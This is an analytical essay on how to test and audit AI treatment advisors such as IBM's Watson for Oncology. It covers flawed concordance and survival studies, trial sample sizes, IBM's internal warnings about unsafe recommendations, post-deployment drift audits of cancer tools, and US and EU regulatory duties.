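Researchers testing a treatment advisor can count relapses and deaths, which, like interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), don't depend on the experts' opinions. An interval cancer can reveal a missed finding in one woman, but a single relapse can't show that the doctor chose the wrong treatment, so researchers have to compare groups of patients to measure the advisor's effect.

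### The survival comparison in Qingdao

In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared groups of patients who had not been randomly assigned. They entered the records of 235 stomach cancer patients from a hospital in Qingdao, China, into Watson for Oncology. The program rated the tumor board's treatment "recommended" or "for consideration" in 128 cases (54.5%). Those patients survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the other 107. The researchers concluded that the program "can help patients achieve a good prognosis".

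The study can't support that conclusion, because every patient received the board's treatment and nobody's care depended on Watson. It compares patients whose treatment happened to match Watson's advice with those whose treatment did not. A trial would compare patients whose board saw the advice with patients whose board did not.

The two groups also differed from the start. Among the matched patients, 21% had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others, and 38% had the most extensive lymph node spread, compared with 52% of the others. At least 91 of the 128 matched patients had surgery, which doctors usually reserve for patients whose cancer they hope to remove completely. The paper gives no comparable count for the other group.

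After Tian and colleagues adjusted for stage, how abnormal the cancer cells looked, and HER2 status, the matched patients' death rate was 37% of the other group's. The abstract gives the adjusted figure as 31%, but the paper's table lists 31% as the figure before adjustment. They did not adjust for the extent of lymph node spread within a stage or for fitness for surgery. Among stage IV patients, who were more alike in how far the disease had spread, survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

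The reasons for the mismatches make it even less likely that Watson's choices benefited patients. In 55 of the 107 mismatched cases, the board had chosen SOX, a combination of two chemotherapy drugs that Watson did not include. Tian and colleagues cite evidence that SOX is similarly safe and effective, and suggest that Watson should offer it. If they are right, receiving SOX instead of Watson's regimen can't explain why these patients died sooner. Adding SOX to Watson would have moved these 55 patients into the matched group and raised agreement to 77.9%, without changing how long any of them lived.

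### The size of a survival trial

A survival trial of a treatment advisor has to be large, mainly because the advice leaves most treatments unchanged. In the Chinese breast cancer study cited by Oehring and colleagues, oncologists changed only 5% of their decisions after seeing Watson's options. Even if all those changes were improvements, the other 95% of patients would dilute the benefit.

Suppose that 60% of patients survive for three years without the advisor, and that each change of treatment raises a patient's chance of doing so by 10 percentage points, which is generous for a switch between two accepted regimens. If the advice changes 5% of treatments, survival in the whole group rises by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, to 60.5%. The formula for comparing two rates then gives

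n = 7.84 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.605 × 0.395) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 150,000 patients per group.

| Share of treatments changed | Three-year survival with the advisor | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 350 |
| 20% | 62% | 9,300 |
| 5% | 60.5% | 150,000 |

Randomizing by doctor requires even more patients. If each doctor treats 50 patients in the trial and 1% of the variation in survival comes from lasting differences between doctors, the required number of patients is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. In the middle row, each group then needs about 13,900 patients and 280 doctors.

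The evaluator can avoid most of this effort by studying only the patients for whom the doctor and the advisor choose different treatments. Doctors would record a plan for every patient while the advisor's recommendation stayed hidden. When the two differed, the trial would randomly assign whether the doctor saw the recommendation. Suppose they differ for 10% of patients and doctors accept the advice in half of those cases, so that it changes 5% of treatments, as before. Survival among that 10% would rise from 60% to 65%, and the trial would need about 1,470 such patients per group. Finding them would require screening about 29,000 patients, a tenth of the 300,000 that the ordinary trial would need.

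This design concentrates on cases where one hospital's preferences differ from another's, so it also tests more directly the practices the advisor learned from the hospital that trained it. Each doctor would see advice for some patients and not others, so some of it would affect the care of patients assigned to go without it. Doctors should still receive warnings about immediate dangers for patients in both groups, such as a drug that the patient's kidneys can't tolerate.

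Earlier endpoints can make a trial shorter. Relapses, serious side effects and unplanned hospital stays occur sooner than deaths and are often more common, and patients can report their quality of life within weeks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints that researchers can clearly attribute to the model and those, such as mortality, that matter more to patients but have many other causes.

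The choice of outcome can also favor one hospital's values. For the hypothetical woman in her seventies, a trial that counted recurrences would favor the advisor trained at the hospital that gives her radiation, while a trial that counted weeks of treatment or travel would favor the advisor trained at the hospital that doesn't. Reporting several outcomes separately lets readers apply their own priorities.

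A trial with an early endpoint can still need many patients. The researchers in Kenya combined several kinds of treatment failure over 14 days, but only about 2% of patients had one. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting modest gains in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. The formula gives a similar result, with about 73,000 patients per group needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, before any allowance for clustering. Trials of sicker patients can be smaller because bad outcomes are more common.

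Trials also need early results because the developer of a language-model advisor will probably have replaced the tested version by the time three-year survival results arrive. A practical plan would combine a trial that uses earlier endpoints with longer follow-up of the same patients and monitoring after adoption.

### The parachute argument

Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a trial before selling Watson for Oncology. He told STAT that many accepted medical practices have no randomized trial supporting them, and asked, "Has there ever been a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers?" He argued that there had not been one because the benefit of parachutes was intuitively obvious, and that the benefit of bringing the best information to medical decisions was obvious too.

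Norden was right that some treatments don't need a trial. If 99% of people who jump from a plane die without a parachute and 1% die with one, the formula for comparing two rates gives a sample size of 0.16 people per group, so one jump with a parachute and one without would be more than enough. The effect is enormous and immediate, and nothing else plausibly explains it.

Watson for Oncology had none of these advantages. Its comparator was usually an oncologist who already had a reasonable plan. Any benefit would have taken months or years to appear, and the advice could also do harm, as it might have for the Chinese patient with tuberculosis. In the calculation above, a trial of an advisor that changed 5% of treatments would need 150,000 patients per group to detect a benefit, even though every change was a large improvement. Doctors using the advisor could not notice an effect that small,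 so their confidence in it is poor evidence that it helps patients.

The argument also assumes that Watson supplied the best information, which a trial would have had to test. Where the evidence was thin, Watson supplied the preferences of doctors in New York. The trials of language models give further reason to distrust intuition. In Nigeria, health workers overwhelmingly found the advice helpful, but physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. In Kenya, experts approved of most of the advice, but patients did not do significantly better when their officers had it.

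IBM also had commercial reasons to avoid a trial. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author of a book on AI in health care, told STAT that regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one, and that a marginal result would be bad news for the company. Pilar Ossorio argued that a product should have to be proven safe and effective before it has a role in treating patients.

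Norden's argument is most persuasive for a hospital without oncologists, like UB Songdo in Mongolia, where the benefit could have been much larger. But a larger benefit also takes fewer patients to detect. If the program raised the share of acceptable treatments from 50% to 76% (the illustrative figures used earlier for that hospital), a trial would need only about 50 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. The trial would not measure survival, but independent oncologists could have judged the treatments within weeks.

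## Audits after the system is in use

A trial tests one version of an advisor, with the patients and users of one period. By the time a hospital reads the results, it may be using another version, treating different patients or following new guidelines. A post-deployment audit is a planned check of the advisor's advice, use and effects as these conditions change.

### What changes after release

Treatment standards can change faster than software is updated. Mark Kris described how a conference presentation changed lung cancer guidance within a week. Watson for Oncology's next update could have been up to two months away. In that time, a hospital that saw ten affected patients a month could have received outdated advice for up to 20 of them without any software fault.

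Other cancer tools have the same problem. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* warns that a change in guidelines can make automatic tumor outlines outdated. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) recommends periodic revalidation because new evidence can change what a genetic variant means for treatment.

The software changes too. IBM said in 2018 that it had released 11 updates to Watson for Oncology in the previous year. Chinese researchers tested version 17.1 and Korean researchers later tested version 18.9, but many published studies did not report the version. When two of those studies found different agreement rates, readers could not tell whether the hospitals differed or the program had changed. With language models, a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name.

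Patients and their records also change. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, used a model to predict which chronically ill patients were likely to need hospital care. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. That test had little influence on the model's predictions, but the same shift in a more important input could have changed which patients nurses contacted first.

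### IBM's internal warnings

In June and July 2017, shortly before leaving IBM, Andrew Norden presented slides highly critical of Watson for Oncology. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018) describes the portions its reporters saw. According to the slides, customers and IBM's medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

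According to the slides, the training was largely to blame. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the program on invented cases. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and had been "determined without statistical input". Advice that looked like Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice could therefore have reflected one doctor's habit. Nigam Shah, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told STAT that users believed they were getting the whole hospital's consensus but were getting only that of a small subset.

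The slides also stated that the hospital's recommendations departed from the NCCN guidelines and sometimes reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". This fits the later study of 1,977 Chinese breast cancer patients, in which the program followed those guidelines less often than the Chinese oncologists did.

The most serious example involved a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. The program recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label carries a prominent warning about fatal bleeding and against use in patients who are bleeding seriously. The New York doctors would presumably have rejected this advice too, so it was an error rather than a local preference.

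Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation came from system testing and that no real patient had received it. If so, the error harmed nobody but was still evidence about the product, because testing is meant to show what a program would recommend for real patients. IBM said that it had improved the program in response to feedback and new evidence, and had added national guidelines for several cancers. It also called the account "not an accurate or timely representation", as Morris (2018) reported in Fortune. Neither organization said in its reply whether the program still gave the dangerous advice.

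Morris also wrote that no patients were harmed, while STAT reported only that the documents did not mention any harm. STAT did not report how many recommendations IBM's specialists and customers had checked. Five unsafe recommendations among 100 would be alarming, but five among 100,000 might compare well with human doctors. A list of complaints can reveal a fault, but auditors need a planned sample to measure how common it is.

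In the slides, Norden also criticized IBM's evidence, describing the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely" and warning that a rigorous study would be "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best". That September, STAT published Norden's parachute argument against requiring a trial.

Norden proposed two remedies. IBM could train the program on more cases, with statisticians setting the minimum number, so that it better reflected Memorial Sloan Kettering's practice. Or it could base the advice on standard guidelines adapted to each location and label the hospital's own approaches as such. More cases would have reduced the influence of any one unusual case, but only the labels would have shown users the hospital's preferences. STAT could not establish whether IBM adopted either proposal.

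### The MD Anderson audit

A University of Texas audit of another Watson project, the Oncology Expert Advisor, is sometimes relevant to the same debate, but it examined spending, not medical advice. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began developing the advisor with IBM in 2012. IBM told STAT that this work was separate from Watson for Oncology.

*University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (McCallion, 2017) reports that the project cost $62.1 million. The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded only one of seven service agreements through a competitive process. The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence* reports that they found evidence of proper review and approval for only two of ten sampled invoices. The auditors stated that their results were not "an opinion on the scientific basis or functional capabilities" of the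 system.

The advisor never entered clinical use, so the audit offers no evidence about its effect on patients. IBM called the project a success and said MD Anderson could probably have deployed the advisor. But according to the audit, as quoted in the technology magazine CIO, IBM and the university agreed that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use".

MD Anderson replaced its electronic records system in 2016, and nobody updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with the new one. A similar change at a hospital already using an advisor could leave the advisor basing its advice on old or incomplete records.

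### Published audits of cancer tools

Some of the clearest evidence that models deteriorate comes from those that predict death, because evaluators can later check who died. *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022) examined a model that doctors used to identify patients who might benefit from an early conversation about their wishes for future care. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the model's ability to identify high-risk patients fell substantially and stayed lower.

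An audit can miss a decline in a model's performance if it checks only whether the model ranks patients correctly. Suppose a model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least 40%, and missing laboratory tests lower every patient's score by ten percentage points. The ranking stays the same, but patients who would have scored between 40% and 50% are no longer flagged, so their doctors receive no prompt.

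A model can also come into wide use before anyone outside the company that sells it has checked it. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* tested a vendor's model on 1,399 patients with metastatic cancer. Various medical centers were already using the model, but the researchers knew of no earlier independent validation.

To find the cause of a decline in performance, evaluators need to separate sudden shocks from slow change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a general risk model in the US Veterans Health Administration, did this by measuring performance over a period before the pandemic, a period spanning its start, and the two combined. Comparing only the first and last years would have mixed the pandemic's effect with gradual change.

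Treatment advice is harder to audit because nobody later learns which treatment was right. Radiotherapy outlining has a similar difficulty, but hospitals have audited it in routine use. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month audit of a commercial tool at a London hospital trust. The tool outlined healthy organs that radiation should avoid, and about 40 staff reviewed the outlines. For 1,255 patients, a script compared each automatic outline with the version the staff approved.

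The share of outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. This was partly because the vendor improved the heart outline after feedback and staff configured the software to draw the spinal cord slightly larger. Staff also changed their own way of outlining the top of the thigh bone to match the software's. Even without those organs, the unedited share rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

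For those remaining organs, the average similarity between the automatic and final outlines hardly changed, which suggests that staff had mostly stopped making small edits. Staff said they no longer corrected details that would not affect treatment. Mason and colleagues think this shift was probably partly deliberate and partly due to automation bias, but their method can't separate the two.

The audit found that in one two-month period, the software outlined only the lower part of the esophagus in 5 of 11 patients. The hospital reported this fault to the vendor. In the unusual cases that the audit identified, either staff had corrected the problem or it had no clinical effect.

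Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, compared three groups of 50 rectal cancer patients at a Beijing cancer hospital. The first group was treated before the hospital introduced its own outlining system in 2018, the second while it used that system, and the third after it installed a new version in December 2024.

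To measure the system's influence, the researchers also ran the first version on scans of patients whose doctors had worked entirely by hand. Its outlines of healthy organs had an average Dice score of 0.80 against these manual outlines. Once doctors could see and edit the system's outlines, the same software scored 0.88 against their final outlines, because these had moved toward the machine's. For the area to irradiate, the score rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, which could be due to chance.

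After the update, the scores rose to 0.95 for healthy organs and 0.93 for the area to irradiate. The failure rate (the share of automatic outlines that differed from the final ones by more than a set limit) fell from 3.30% to 0.64%. These figures alone don't prove the new version was better, because they would also improve if doctors edited less.

The researchers therefore had two senior oncologists rate unedited outlines for 21 patients without knowing which version had produced them. The oncologists gave 20 of the new version's outlines at least 4 out of 5, compared with 6 of the old version's. This is much stronger evidence of a real improvement. However, as in the Toronto study, the hospital's own oncologists judged software trained on the hospital's patients.

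### An audit, step by step

The first step is to decide who will check what. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for checking changes in the model's behavior, and the hospitals that use it responsible for checking safety in everyday clinical work. Hospitals need to know when developers changed the software, and developers need the hospitals' information on what happened to patients.

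Audits need a log of each use. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform that records the inputs, outputs, time, model version and clinician's response for every case. Each model also has a label that states its intended use, known failures and date of last revalidation, and clinicians can't see a model's output until the model has this label. For an advisor trained on expert preferences, the label should also name the source institution, the number of experts who trained it for each cancer, and the dates of their judgments.

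Before release, the evaluator assembles a fixed set of test cases with answers from independent panels, and later reruns them on each new version of the advisor. If the old and new versions each give acceptable advice in 170 of 200 cases, the score is unchanged, but the new version may have corrected 12 old errors and introduced 12 new ones. The evaluator should therefore read every case in which the advice changed. If the advisor is a language model, it should answer each case several times.

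The set should include known failures, such as the bleeding patient. It should also include some cases the developer never sees, because a test stops being independent once its results guide revisions, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out. When the evidence changes, the panels update their answers and keep the old ones on record.

Fixed test cases can't reveal new kinds of patients or show how doctors use the advice. To check both, the evaluator draws random samples of accepted and rejected recommendations each month. Independent specialists judge the sampled cases without knowing what the advisor recommended or what the doctors decided. If the two samples are the same size, the evaluator must weight the results by how often doctors accept and reject the advice. Suppose doctors accept 90% of recommendations, and the specialists find errors in 2% of the accepted ones and 40% of the rejected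 ones. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, not the 21% that a simple average would give.

The evaluator then examines the results by hospital and patient group. If serious errors rise from 2% to 12% at one of five equally busy hospitals, the pooled rate rises only to 4%. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compared separate with pooled monitoring by simulating several hospitals with real breast cancer images. Every method that monitored hospitals separately detected changes better than pooled monitoring, by 1.4% to 10.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed changes and false alarms. However, separate monitoring leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

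When a guideline changes or a regulator issues a safety warning, the hospital runs a separate check. It immediately enters a few affected cases into the system and re-enters them until the advice is up to date. Until then, it can switch off advice for those patients or display a notice. The number of days the correction takes shows how well the developer keeps up with cancer research.

The hospital should also link the log to side effects, unplanned hospital stays, relapses and deaths. A severe bleed soon after a doctor accepts advice to give bevacizumab should prompt a review of that case. But simply comparing patients whose doctors accepted the advice with those whose doctors rejected it would repeat the mistake of the Qingdao survival study, because the two groups may have differed from the start. A hospital group can make a fairer comparison by introducing a new version of the advisor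 at its hospitals in random order.

The evaluator sets thresholds for withdrawal before seeing any results. One confirmed, repeatable recommendation of a dangerous drug should be enough to suspend that kind of advice until the developer finds the cause. For less serious errors, reviewers should keep a running total, which can reveal a problem even when no single month looks disastrous. Suppose they check 50 recommendations a month, expect one error and consider three unacceptable. Each month they add the number of errors to the total and subtract two, never letting the total fall below zero, and act if it exceeds four. Monthly counts of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 4 give totals of 0, 0, 2, 3 and 5, so they act in the fifth month.

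Withdrawal also has to be practical. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend criteria for reversing a release, but a hospital can restore an earlier version only if the vendor keeps it available. If that version is out of date by then, doctors need to be able to work without the advisor.

### How many recommendations to review

A sample with no serious errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen recommendations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

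(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n.

If an audit of 300 accepted recommendations finds no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors is about 1%. A hospital whose doctors accept 10,000 recommendations a year could still have about 100 serious errors among them.

| Highest error rate the hospital wants to rule out | Accepted recommendations to review, with no serious error found |
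|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If reviewers find one error in the 300 recommendations, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. They would need to review about 473 recommendations and find only one error to bring the limit back to 1%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every serious error. If they recognize only 80%, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 373 recommendations instead of 299.

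The same 300 reviews give much weaker assurance about each part of the service. Divided equally among five hospitals, they give an upper limit of about 5% for each. If the vendor releases 11 versions a year, reviewing 300 recommendations for each version would take 3,300 reviews a year. A hospital could combine versions when the advice on the fixed cases has not changed in any important way, and do extra reviews for cancers where the advice has changed. It should report those extra reviews separately, because they are not a random sample of all the advice.

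### Legal duties

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To be exempt, software must not analyze medical images, and it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Tools that outline organs on scans are therefore devices, while an advisor that works from written records may be exempt. Device law doesn't require the maker of an exempt advisor to monitor its performance or report injuries.

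The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The nonbinding guidance recommends describing the software's logic, data and validation in plain language. A list of supporting articles would not have met the purpose of this recommendation for Watson for Oncology, because its advice came from doctors' judgments. The FDA has also recognized automation bias as a risk, particularly when clinicians must act too quickly to review the advice.

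A separate US health department rule, HTI-1, covers predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health record software. It requires developers to tell users how relevant the training data is to the intended setting, what external testing was done, if any, and how often someone checks the tool's validity. It does not explicitly require them to disclose whose judgments were used as labels. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosure requirements.

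The European Union's AI Act is more demanding. For high-risk systems, it requires developers to manage the origin and labeling of their data and to consider the specific setting where people will use the system. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias. Developers must monitor the system after release, and organizations that use it also have monitoring duties.

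These duties don't yet apply. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists separately, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, but a hospital that wants to know whose preferences an advisor learned may still have to ask. It can make the answer a condition of purchase, along with advance notice of new versions and access to the logs it needs for an audit.
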